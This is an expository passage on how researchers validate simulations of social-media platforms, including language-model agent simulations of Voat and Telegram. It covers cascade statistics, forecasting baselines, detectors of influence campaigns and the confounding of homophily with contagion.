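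Researchers often report a significance test along with the distance, but a larger distance can be less statistically significant. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) compared cascades of true, false and imprecise content in Chile. In one of its comparisons, the distance between true and imprecise content was 0.195, with a p-value of about 0.17. The distance between true and false content was smaller, at 0.175, but had a p-value of about 0.06. A likely reason is that there were fewer cascades of imprecise content. The distance is more informative than the p-value when comparing a simulation with real data, because the simulation can generate as many cascades as its builders like, and with enough real data even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

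Networks need other statistics. A user's degree is the number of other users they are connected to, and researchers compare both its average and its distribution. Assortativity measures whether connected users are alike, in their opinions or in their degree. For opinions, one common version is

(share of links within camps − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

If two camps are equally active and 80% of links are within a camp, assortativity is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, because random linking would put 50% of links within a camp. If one camp accounts for 90% of all link ends, random linking would put 82% of links within a camp, and the same 80% gives an assortativity of −0.11. Users in that second network interact with the other camp slightly more often than they would by chance, even though 80% of links are within a camp.

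### Reproducing the facts with a simple contagion model

Very simple models can reproduce some of these facts. Goel and colleagues tried to reproduce their Twitter findings with a model in which a post spreads like a disease. One user in a network of 25 million posts something. Each follower reshares it with a fixed probability, as does each follower of anyone who reshares it, until nobody new reshares it. The users have no opinions, memories or feeds, and the posts have no content.

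They tried four versions, which differed in the network and in whether some posts were more contagious than others.

| Followers per user | Contagiousness of posts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar for everyone | The same | No heavy tail |
| Similar for everyone | Varies | Heavy tail, but size and structural virality are too closely related |
| Heavy-tailed | The same | Matches most of the facts, but cascades of the same size are too alike in shape |
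| Heavy-tailed | Varies | No more variety of shape, and size and structural virality are again too closely related |

The third version did best when the average number of followers, multiplied by the chance that each one reshares, was about 0.5. It then roughly matched the frequency of popular cascades, their average structural virality and the weak link between size and shape. The match on frequency is looser than it sounds, because Goel and colleagues put the real figure at about one in 1,000 when they assess the model but at one in 4,000 when they describe the data. These results required about 100 billion simulated cascades because popular ones are so rare.

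A heavy-tailed cascade distribution is therefore weak evidence that a simulation represents people well. A simulation with language-model agents may produce one simply because its builders gave a few accounts enormous followings. Matching the variety of cascade shapes is a harder test, and none of the four versions passed it. Goel and colleagues note that reproducing some findings doesn't show that a model explains them correctly, although failing to reproduce them can rule a model out.

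Even the shape of cascades can be less informative than it appears. Earlier research had found that true and false news spread through differently shaped cascades on Twitter. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) showed that these differences disappear when one compares only cascades of the same size. Larger cascades have more room for long chains, so news that spreads more widely also tends to have deeper cascades. A simulation that reproduces the sizes of true and false cascades may therefore reproduce the difference in shape automatically, so matching both patterns may not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

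But cascades of pictures, videos, news and petitions still differed in shape at equal sizes, so shape can carry information beyond size. A modeller can check whether it does by grouping real and simulated cascades by size and comparing shapes within each group.

### The retraction of a model that seemed to fit

A model's match to one fact can reveal little about its other predictions, as an ancestor of SimSoM illustrates. *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017), the retracted article on true and false news, describes this earlier model. Its agents choose between posting and resharing, as SimSoM's do, but they follow a simpler sharing rule, favouring the higher-quality messages among a limited number of recent ones in their feeds.

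This was enough to reproduce the heavy-tailed popularity of hashtags on Twitter, which follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.94. The basic version, in which all agents are alike, matched this pattern when fewer than 20% of posts were new. The share of new posts varied enormously among real Twitter users, but for the average user in the team's sample it was about 75%, well above the level needed for the match.

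The article's main claim relied on matching a different pattern, the equal popularity of true and false news on Facebook. This seemed to imply that users' information overload and limited attention could explain the spread of fake news without bots. Dozens of news outlets covered the study.

The team discovered the mistake in 2018 while trying to reproduce its own results. According to a press account quoted in *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers* (2019), the researchers immediately alerted the journal, which deliberated for almost a year before retracting the article. An editor's note added to Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*, dates the retraction to 7 January 2019 and attributes it to a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. In the corrected results, information overload still helped low-quality posts spread, but not enough to explain the Facebook data.

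A later version of the paper makes the weaker claim that high-quality information has "little advantage" but still reports the match with hashtag popularity, so checking against that pattern alone would not have revealed the error.

### Thirty simulated months of a Voat forum

Tomašević and colleagues made one of the more careful comparisons between language-model agents and a real platform. They ran a 30-day simulation of Voat's technology forum 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. Many earlier studies reported a single run, which cannot show how much the results vary by chance.

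Each agent had a short persona with an age, education level, political leaning, set of interests and tendency towards toxic language. All the leanings were right of centre, to reflect the site. At each turn, an agent chose from a small random set of actions that could include posting, commenting, reading, searching or sharing a link. The links came from a list of 1,000 posted by real users. The agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because standard chatbots tend to be too polite for a forum like this. They had no memory of their own, but the program showed them up to three earlier items when they opened a thread.

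The team counted a measure as matching if the 99% confidence intervals for the simulated and real averages overlapped.

| Average over 30 days | Simulation | Real forum | Intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
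| Average thread size | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
| Average degree | 2.72 | 2.31 | No |
| Clustering (how often a user's contacts are also in contact) | 0.017 | 0.004 | No |
| Core's share of the largest connected group | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

Most of the matches are on the overall scale of activity, which the team had calibrated using ten other periods from the same forum. Those periods averaged 576 users, 618 opening posts and 32 daily active users. A program that repeated these averages would also have fallen within the real forum's intervals on all three measures. Its 665 comments would have matched the real forum too, which the simulation failed to do. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard when the real figures vary a lot from month to month, and Tomašević and colleagues describe the overlaps as coarse agreement.

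The simulation was much less accurate about who did the posting. The most active 1% of agents wrote about 5% of opening posts, compared with 30% for real users. The best-connected 1% held 7% of all connections, compared with 20%. Both networks had a core and a periphery, but the simulated core was almost four times as large a share of the network and less densely connected. Repeated interactions occurred on 5.9% of links between agents, compared with 8.7% between real users. The team suspects that these errors came from the cap on how much each agent could do in a turn, the simplified feed and the lack of memory. The errors would matter in a test of an influence operation that depends on winning over a few very prominent users, because the simulation has hardly any such users.

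The simulation's average toxicity was fairly close to the real forum's, at 0.143 versus 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error was much larger for opening posts. Simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, which was partly offset in the average because simulated comments were slightly less toxic than real comments. In a shorter trial, giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by almost half, so the personas the researchers originally wrote accounted for much of the toxicity.

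The simulation matched the real forum better on subject matter, with 99.6% of the topics in its threads resembling some topic on the forum. However, the agents were sharing the forum's own links and had interests chosen from a list of technology subjects, so they had little opportunity to talk about anything else. The test also did not measure whether the simulation covered everything that real users discussed.

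Agents in a conversation also adopted similar wording, as people do. The similarity weakened as comments got further apart and levelled off after three turns, just where earlier comments dropped out of the agents' view. The pattern was therefore a product of a program setting, but a researcher who checked only whether agents' wording converged could have mistaken it for realistic social behaviour.

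### Whether simulated discussions look real to readers

Researchers can also show simulated discussions to people and ask whether they look real, instead of comparing statistics. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a Reddit post with two discussions of it side by side, the original and one written by a language model (GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B). Participants knew that one was machine-written and had to pick the human one. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the team had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants.

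Participants chose correctly 61% of the time and mistook the simulated discussion for the human one the other 39%. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, but guessing would produce 50%, so participants could still tell the difference to some extent. Longer discussions weren't reliably easier to judge. Participants did better against GPT-4o (66% correct) than against Llama 3 (56%). Both models date from 2024, and the gap suggests that realism depends on how a company trains its model as well as on how capable the model is.

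The team also asked participants how they had decided. Among the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time, most mentioned style, such as formal or overly polished language. About a fifth mentioned conformity, such as simulated users agreeing with each other too much. Some said the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had told the models to match the length of the real ones.

The simulated discussions deliberately copied the structure of the real ones. Each simulated comment answered the same comment as its human counterpart and had roughly the same number of words, so the comparison tested only the wording. The language models didn't decide whether to comment, whom to answer or when to stop, which are the decisions that determine how far a message spreads.

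A simulation can therefore convince human readers but fail to match aggregate statistics, or the reverse. If a program attached real comments to randomly chosen users, each comment would read like a human's, but the network would be wrong. Similarly, someone reading a single simulated Voat thread could not tell that the month's opening posts were spread too evenly among users. SimSoM, in contrast, produces realistic reshare counts but no text.

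Realistic wording matters more for testing a detector that looks for odd phrasing, while realistic aggregates matter more for testing one that looks for unusual patterns of resharing. Checking for either does not test how simulated users react to a campaign. Participants in the Collective Turing Test never saw how a simulated user responded to an attempt at persuasion.

### What platform data leave out

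Researchers can check a simulation only against facts they can observe, and platforms hide some of the most useful ones. To reconstruct reshare cascades, Goel and colleagues used Twitter's full stream of posts and records of who followed whom. They estimate that they identified the source of a reshare correctly about 95% of the time. For the quarter of reshares that credited nobody, they had to assume the user had seen the most recent copy in their feed. When they tested this assumption, it was right about 79% of the time.

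X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads typically credit every reshare to the original poster, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains. Taken at face value, these records make every cascade look like a pure broadcast, with a structural virality of about 2. Researchers can try to infer the real paths, but this requires many assumptions, and the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. This makes the shape of large cascades, which the simple contagion model failed to reproduce, one of the hardest properties to check.

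Reddit doesn't reveal who follows whom. Sittar and colleagues inferred these ties from users who repeatedly commented on each other's posts, so a simulation calibrated to their network would match an estimate. They also kept only the first ten comments on each post, so the dataset is unsuitable for checking how long discussions get.

Getting any data in bulk has also become harder. In 2023, X ended free access to the programming interface that researchers used to collect tweets automatically. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Older datasets remain available, which helps explain why some recent simulations are still checked against platforms as they were years ago.

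In 2026, the main legal route to newer data is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest platforms. Eligible researchers can ask a platform for public data and, since October 2025, can also apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to elections and civic discourse, so a study of influence operations could qualify. Compliance has been a problem. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

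The Voat records show who posted and commented but not who read what, so Tomašević and colleagues had to guess how often their agents should read or search. Non-public data could fill this gap. Most people who see a campaign's posts will never reply or reshare, so they don't appear in public data.

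## Testing a simulation on events it was not fitted to

Researchers can keep adjusting a simulation until it matches patterns they already know. To prevent this, they test it on held-out data, which they set aside until the model is finished. They usually hold out the most recent data, because a later period may contain events unlike any in the data used for fitting. Such events help test the third premise of the certification argument, that a simulation's mechanisms still hold when the input is new. For example, a model fitted to a quiet spring could be tested on a summer with a war, though a war is a very different input from a covert campaign.

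### Why a forecast needs a baseline

A later period can also be easy to predict, since most weeks on a platform resemble the week before. A simulation's accuracy therefore means little until researchers compare it with that of a baseline, a simple forecast such as the one in the Voat study, which repeated earlier averages. *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries* (Ng, Mubang and colleagues, 2022) argues that without baselines, whether a fit is good enough is "left to the eye of the beholder".

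A skill score expresses the comparison as a single number:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Ng and colleagues tested several baselines on Twitter and YouTube discussions of three political subjects. Each baseline forecast a whole week, hour by hour, without using any data from that week. The simplest repeated the previous week's activity. ARIMA, a standard statistical method, predicts each hour from a weighted sum of earlier hours and earlier errors. In a Hawkes process, each post briefly raises the chance of more posts. The table shows how far each baseline's forecast was from the actual total Twitter activity for the week.

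| Subject | Replay of previous week | ARIMA | Hawkes process |
|---|---|---|---|
| China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, 2020 | 0.6% | 271% | 76% |
| Chinese projects in East Africa, 2020 | 44% | 33% | 39% |
| Political crisis in Venezuela, 2019 | 68% | 36% | 75% |

A simulation that was off by 5% on the first total would have a skill relative to the replay of 1 − 5/0.64, or about −6.8, while one that was off by 40% on Venezuela would have a skill of 0.41. The replay did badly on Venezuela because the test week included an attempt to bring humanitarian aid into the country and violent standoffs over it. When Ng and colleagues combined six measures of error, the replay seemed to be the strongest baseline overall, but it came last on the Venezuelan Twitter data.

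The measure of error can also favour the wrong forecast. Suppose a topic attracts 10, 100, 10 and 10 posts in four successive hours. One forecast puts the surge an hour late, and another predicts 30 posts every hour. Root mean squared error, a common measure, is the square root of the average squared hourly error. It is 64 for the late surge and 39 for the constant forecast, so the forecast with no surge scores better. Ng and colleagues found the same problem in practice, where ARIMA had the lowest error of this kind on 23 of their 30 series, although many of its forecasts were unrealistically smooth or regular. Researchers who study influence operations often care most about sudden surges, so they need a measure that checks for surges directly.

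### SocialSim and the GitHub challenge

DARPA hoped its SocialSim simulation programme would help analysts study adversaries' disinformation campaigns. The programme's plan contrasted two kinds of model. Top-down models treat a population as mostly uniform, so they scale easily but can miss important differences between people. Bottom-up models, such as agent-based ones, can be more accurate but are hard to run at large scale.

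As a first step, DARPA challenged research teams to simulate GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories and work on it together. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes one winning team's work. The team trained its models on activity from August 2017 and the second half of January 2018. The models then had to predict which users would do what, to which repositories and when, throughout February 2018. This meant simulating about 3 million users performing 30 million actions on 6 million repositories.

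The team had also tried samples of tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, but the results were inconsistent and often misleading. Simulations with language-model agents usually have far fewer agents. The GitHub agents were simple enough that a full run took about 20 minutes on one computer.

The team compared six kinds of agent. In general, the most successful drew its actions from a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same throughout the run. Suppose a user performed 60 actions in the past month, of which 45 added code to one repository and 15 were comments on another. The agent for that user acts about twice a day, adding code to the first repository 75% of the time and commenting on the second 25% of the time. Blythe and colleagues say the method succeeded because it kept separate information about each user and because GitHub users change their habits slowly.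 Old data still made results worse, and most of the agents did best with just one month of history.

No method was best on every measure in *The DARPA SocialSim Challenge* (Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper by the same team. In its results, shown below, the second column gives the error in the number of people contributing to a repository each day. The third shows how well each model predicted the number of events involving issues, such as bug reports, in each repository, where 1 would be perfect.

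| Model | Error in daily contributors (lower is better) | Fit to issue counts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the previous two weeks | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian model using general rates of behaviour | 12.3 | 0.05 |
| Machine-learned links between users and repositories | 10.1 | 0.58 |
| Three versions of the stationary model | 13.9 to 16.1 | 0.74 to 0.75 |

The replay did as well as any other method on daily contributors but worst on the other measure. A team that reported only daily contributors would have concluded that its agents added nothing.

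The success of the stationary model also shows a limit of held-out testing. In the model's basic form, agents cannot respond to messages, because the probabilities of their actions stay fixed throughout the run. If researchers added an influence campaign, its simulated effect would be zero regardless of its content. Accurate predictions for an ordinary month are therefore no evidence that a simulation responds correctly to a campaign.

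Later work in the programme made agents more responsive to current conditions. Murić, Tregubov and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks*, simulated hundreds of thousands of users across Twitter, Reddit and GitHub. Their agents used machine learning to combine a user's history with conditions such as the tweets available at that moment.

As SocialSim teams moved from software to politics, three difficulties became prominent. First, events outside the platform drove much of the activity, as in Venezuela, so models needed news as an input. Second, coordinated campaigns could push discussions in unexpected directions. They also make the training data hard to interpret, since a model fitted to a period with an undetected campaign will treat the campaign's activity as normal. Third, the ranking algorithms that decide who sees which message are secret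 and can change between the training period and the test. The teams were better at predicting how many people would discuss a topic than which people would.

### Information that leaks from the held-out period

A held-out test works only if the model has no information about the test period. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) points out that some simulators with language-model agents receive the real sequence of participants and only have to generate what each one said. That sequence can reveal much about what comes next, for instance if a campaign's supporters arrive first and its critics later.

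Zhang and colleagues built OpenSim, a simulator that forecasts how many people will post and then selects them from a pool of users. They compared it with an existing method that was given the real participants. The table shows how far the simulated distributions were from the real ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Language model | Existing method, given the real participants | OpenSim, pool specific to the event | OpenSim, external pool |
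|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

OpenSim beat the existing method when its pool was specific to the event. With an external pool, it did much worse on the smaller model and only matched the existing method on the larger one. A large part of its accuracy therefore came from information about who was likely to take part, which researchers planning for a future campaign would have to guess.

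The test events may also appear in a language model's training data. A model trained on coverage of an election may reproduce the public's reaction instead of predicting it, so the safest test uses events that happened after the model's training ended.

### TeleTwin's test on the Iran–Israel war

TeleTwin, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis released in October 2026, is one of the most thorough held-out tests of a simulation with language-model agents. It simulates part of Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. The data are 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, about a fifth of them concerning the conflicts between Israel and Gaza or Iran. The messages date from March to August 2025, and the test period begins on 1 June.

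The test period included the Iran–Israel war of 13–24 June. The channels posted 10,201 messages about the conflicts on the war's first day, compared with 2,122 on the busiest day of the earlier period. The war was therefore far outside the range of the simulation's calibration data. The language model behind the agents, Qwen2.5-72B, came out in September 2024, so its training data could not have included the war.

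The simulation covers the 124 channels that posted most about the conflicts. Twenty belong to governments or state media, and the program replays their real messages at the original times. Four others posted nothing before June, so they had no history from which to build agents. Language-model agents simulate the remaining 100, with one agent for each channel.

The replayed channels reported the war as it happened, so TeleTwin only had to predict how the other channels would respond to the official news, not that a war would start. This is a reasonable task for a test environment, where researchers would also supply the campaign themselves and study only the response.

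Each simulated hour works as follows:

1. The program publishes the real messages from government and state-media channels.
2. For each agent, it multiplies three figures from the March–May data: messages per active day, the share of days on which the channel was active, and the share of its messages that fell in that hour of the day. A channel with 20 messages per active day that was active on 90% of days and sent 10% of its messages in that hour would have an expected output of 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 messages.
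3. The program converts this figure into a number of sessions, drawn at random. The example channel would have about 1.2 on average.
4. In each session, the language model receives the channel's description, eight of its old posts and up to 12 recent messages from official channels and from channels it used to forward. It can write posts or forward messages, up to five in all.
5. The new messages become available to other agents in the next hour.

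Some of the simulation's behaviour is fitted, and some is left to emerge.

| Fitted to March–May data | Left to the language model |
|---|---|
| Usual posting rate and active hours | Whether to post more or less than usual in a session |
| Share of messages that are forwards | Which messages to forward, and so how cascades grow |
| Language, description and sample posts | What to write, including how much about the conflicts |

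Antonakaki and Ioannidis first tried to control the share of forwards through the prompt, but small changes in wording moved it between 2% and 24%, when the real share was about 10%. They instead had the program set the number of forwards and let the language model choose the messages.

The agents also wrote too much about the conflicts. In a trial on 26 May, 52% of their messages were about the conflicts, compared with 19% of real messages. In this first version, up to half of each agent's sample posts were about the conflicts. A second version matched the samples to the channel's real mix of topics, which reduced the share to 40%. Telling the agents the right proportion in the prompt did not help.

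The team discovered this problem while analysing the held-out period, but tested the correction only on May data. They also chose which channels to simulate by counting messages over all six months, including the test period. Neither decision gave the agents any content from the future, so the effect on the results is probably small. Selecting the channels by their activity up to May would have made the test stricter.

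### How closely TeleTwin followed the real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared TeleTwin with two baselines that use no language model. The static baseline posts at each channel's usual rate and takes its text at random from the channel's old posts. The reactive baseline does the same but speeds up when official channels post more. If the official channels post four times as much as usual, the other channels post twice as much as usual. The table shows the results of the first version of TeleTwin for the whole test period.

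| | TeleTwin | Reactive baseline | Static baseline | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages, relative to real | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Share about the conflicts | 52% | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| Correlation with real daily volume about the conflicts | 0.86 | 0.64 | Slightly below 0 | 1 |
| Volume on 13 June, relative to the week before | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Cascades that reached four or more channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
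| Largest cascade, in channels | 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation of 0.86 is TeleTwin's best result. Attention to the conflicts rose and fell on roughly the right days, although no prompt told the agents that a war had begun or that they should post more. But correlation ignores the size of the changes. If the simulated daily volume always changed by exactly a tenth as much as the real volume, the correlation would still be 1. TeleTwin could therefore reach 0.86 even though its volume only doubled on a day when the real volume rose more than tenfold.

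The response was weak partly because the agents already wrote too much about the conflicts, which left them less room to react. The second version, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran only for 1–24 June, reached a peak of 3.0 instead of 2.2. The design also limited the peak. News does not change the number of sessions, and a session produces 1.9 messages on average and five at most. If half of those messages already concern the conflicts, the volume about them can grow by a factor of at most about (5 / 1.9) × (1 / 0.5) = 5.3, so the first version could not have reproduced the real surge even if every agent had reacted as strongly as possible.

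TeleTwin did better than the reactive baseline, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.81 during the war and the week before it, but this advantage may be smaller than it looks. The baseline drew its text from old posts, so its topics could not shift towards the war. A slightly better baseline would have raised the share of posts about the conflicts whenever official channels wrote more about them. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of TeleTwin's success required a language model.

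TeleTwin's cascades were too large because agents chose the same striking messages more often than real channels do. The baselines erred the other way, producing almost no large cascades. Despite these opposite errors, their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances were nearly the same, at 0.08 for TeleTwin and 0.07 for the baselines. TeleTwin identified which channels were most central to the forwarding network, but it predicted who forwarded whom less accurately than the baselines, which repeated each channel's past forwarding patterns. Of all the links in either the simulated or the real network, 22% appeared in both for TeleTwin, compared with 43% for the baselines.

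The simulated posts were also easy to recognise. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier to separate them from real posts using short sequences of characters, and it reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen simulated post a higher score for being simulated than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A fair comparison is the static baseline's score of 0.66, because even genuine posts from the spring differ from summer ones as the news changes.

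TeleTwin's figures in this comparison come from one run of each version, while the baselines' figures are averages of three runs. A three-month run took about 29 hours on a specialised processor. Nobody yet knows how much TeleTwin's results would vary between runs.

### Detectors inside and outside the simulation

TeleTwin's main purpose was to test detectors of influence operations. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model write campaigns about invented organisations and rumours, then planted them in the data without posting anything on Telegram. In the first set of tests, only the campaign channels were synthetic. The 20 campaigns differed in wording, timing, size and intensity.

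The most successful detector looked for semantic similarity, or similarity of meaning. It converts each post into a list of numbers such that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It then counts the pairs of similar posts that two channels publish within six hours of each other and adjusts for how much they post:

strength of tie = similar pairs / √(posts by first channel × posts by second channel)

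The detector scores each channel's suspiciousness by adding up its five strongest ties. In 18 of the 20 campaigns, it had an AUC of 1.00 to two decimal places, meaning that campaign channels almost always scored higher than ordinary ones. Simpler detectors, which look for traces such as identical text or shared links, worked only on campaigns that left those traces.

The two lowest-intensity campaigns were harder to find. The detector's AUC was 0.94 for one and 0.87 for the other. Ordinary channels greatly outnumber campaign channels, so even at an AUC of 0.87, about 25 of the 195 ordinary channels ranked above the average campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from that campaign. Catching 80% of its channels would have meant wrongly flagging 17% of ordinary ones, including 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics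 but none of the eight Israeli channels.

In the second set of tests, the campaign channels operated inside TeleTwin, among simulated channels. All the detectors failed. The semantic detector's AUC was about 0.6 for a type of campaign it had detected perfectly in real data. To catch 80% of the campaign channels across these tests, it had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary channels.

The main problem was that, by the detector's standard, the whole simulated network looked like a coordinated campaign even when it contained only ordinary channels. With no campaign present, the median suspicion score was 0.14 for real channels and 6.1 for their simulated counterparts, which is about 40 times higher. If every channel published 100 posts in a week and its five strongest ties were equal, a score of 0.14 would mean about three similar pairs of posts with each of those five channels, and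 a score of 6.1 would mean about 122. The agents used the same language model to comment on the same official news, so many of their posts had nearly the same meaning.

TeleTwin matched the real channels' total volume and roughly followed the timing of their attention to the war, but neither match showed that its posts were too similar to one another for this detector to work. Researchers could have discovered this problem before adding any campaign by running the detector on ordinary simulated traffic and comparing the scores with those from real traffic. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that builders of such simulations routinely report such checks.

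The tests do not show how much of the failure came from this homogeneity, because campaign channels also published more ordinary posts as cover in the simulation (about 45 a day) than in the real data (ten a day). Their four daily campaign posts were therefore a smaller share of their output in the simulation. By the formula above, the extra cover would weaken the ties that those campaign posts create by a factor of about 3.5, while the background score rose by a factor of about 40. The homogeneity was therefore probably the larger cause, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis believe. They could test this by planting campaigns with 45 cover posts a day in the real data.

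Planting campaigns in real data also avoids the homogeneity problem, and it may be the better method for many detector tests. However, real channels in an old dataset cannot react to a planted campaign, while simulated channels can. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis let ordinary agents in TeleTwin see a campaign's posts, those agents published between 24 and 50 posts in a week that restated its claims. When the agents could not see the campaign's posts, they published none. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran each of these tests twice, and the two runs sometimes differed by a factor of two.

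Exposure to the campaign therefore changed what the agents wrote. It is unknown whether real channels would have repeated the claims as often, and the agents' tendency to converge on the same messages may have inflated the numbers. TeleTwin does not simulate subscribers, views or reactions, so it could not measure whether the claims would have persuaded any readers.

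## Why models that fit the same data can disagree about a campaign

Two models can match the same platform data and still lead to different conclusions about a campaign. SimSoM and the best version of Goel and colleagues' contagion model both produce many tiny cascades and a few very large ones. In the contagion model, all posts are equally contagious, so a post's reach depends only on chance and on who shares it. In SimSoM, a post's appeal also matters, and raising it from 0.2 to 1 in the earlier example increased the post's chance of being selected from 19% to 54%. A researcher using the contagion model would conclude that making a campaign's posts more appealing has no effect, while one using SimSoM would conclude that it helps a lot.

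Modellers use the term equifinality for cases where different mechanisms or parameter values produce the same observed patterns. It does little harm when researchers only want to predict more data of the same kind, because the models agree on those predictions. But a campaign changes the system, and the models may disagree about what happens next. Equifinality is therefore a problem for the second premise of the certification argument, that a simulation matches platform data through mechanisms close enough to the real ones.

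### An example with two users

Suppose Ana and Ben are linked on a platform, and each may post about a certain topic. Ana always has the first chance to post. A researcher has records of a huge number of pairs like them and considers two models.

In the shared-interest model, half of all pairs share a trait that the records don't show, such as an interest in the topic. Each user posts with probability 0.8 if the pair has the trait and 0.2 if it doesn't. Ana's posting has no effect on Ben's.

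The contagion model has no hidden trait. Ana posts with probability 0.5. Ben posts with probability 0.68 if Ana did and 0.32 if she didn't.

| Outcome | Shared-interest model | Contagion model | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both post | ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Only Ana posts | ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Only Ben posts | ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.32 | 0.16 |
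| Neither posts | ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.68 | 0.34 |

The two models make exactly the same predictions about records of this kind, so neither collecting more records nor testing the models on held-out ones, such as next month's, can distinguish them.

Suppose a campaign takes over Ana's account and makes it post. Without the campaign, Ben would post with probability 0.5 in either model. In the shared-interest model, the takeover doesn't change whether the pair has the trait, so he still posts with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. In the contagion model, he posts with probability 0.68. The treatment effect is therefore zero in the shared-interest model and 18 percentage points in the contagion model, or about 180 extra posts by the second user across 1,000 pairs.

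When Ana posts of her own accord, Ben posts 68% of the time in both models. In the shared-interest model, her post is evidence that the pair has the trait. The chance that they have it rises from 50% to 80%, so the chance that Ben posts is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A post that the campaign forces is no evidence about the trait, so the chance that they have it stays at 50%. Researchers write the probability that Ben posts as P(Ben posts | Ana posts) when Ana posts of her own accord and as P(Ben posts | do(Ana posts)) when her post is forced, where "do" means that something outside the system caused it.

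Other models fit the records too. If some pairs follow the shared-interest model and the rest follow the contagion model, the records look the same and the effect lies somewhere between 0 and 18 points. Without any assumption about how Ana and Ben are connected, the possible range is wider still. Ana posts anyway in half of all pairs, so the campaign changes nothing there, and these pairs include the 34% in which Ben posts as well. In the other half, Ana stays silent, and nobody has seen what Ben would have done if she had posted. If he would never have posted, the total is 34%. If he always would have, it is 84%. The records are therefore compatible with any effect from −16 to +34 points, even if Ben treats a campaign post exactly like one of Ana's own. (The effect could be negative if many users avoid repeating what a friend has just posted.)

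### Homophily and contagion in real networks

Homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, makes this problem common in real networks. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) introduces it with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A child might say yes because the friend's example is inspiring, or because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining the friend would help keep the child off the bridge only if there is some contagion, meaning that the friend's behavior influences the child's.

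Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without further assumptions, observational data cannot separate contagion from homophily when an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected and how they behave. Following the same people for longer doesn't solve this, and adjusting for recorded traits solves it only if they capture the relevant part of the hidden one. One study of an instant-messaging service matched users on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that some of the apparent contagion could still be due to one it didn't measure.

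Some researchers had hoped to use one-way friendships to distinguish influence from shared traits. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, while a shared trait would seem to connect them equally in both directions. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in a 2007 study of the spread of obesity. Shalizi and Thomas tried it on a simulated network of 400 people who had no influence on each other. Each person had a hidden trait that affected their behaviour, and people preferred to name friends whose trait was close to the middle of the range. If the test worked, the measured difference between the two directions would have centred on zero over 5,000 runs, but it was positive in about 77% of them.

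Contagion can also make a trait look like a cause. In another of their simulations, people chose between two options almost entirely by copying a random neighbour. A fixed trait influenced who was connected to whom but had no effect on the choice. Copying within each cluster still made the trait a statistically significant predictor of the choice, and the direction of the association reversed during a single run.

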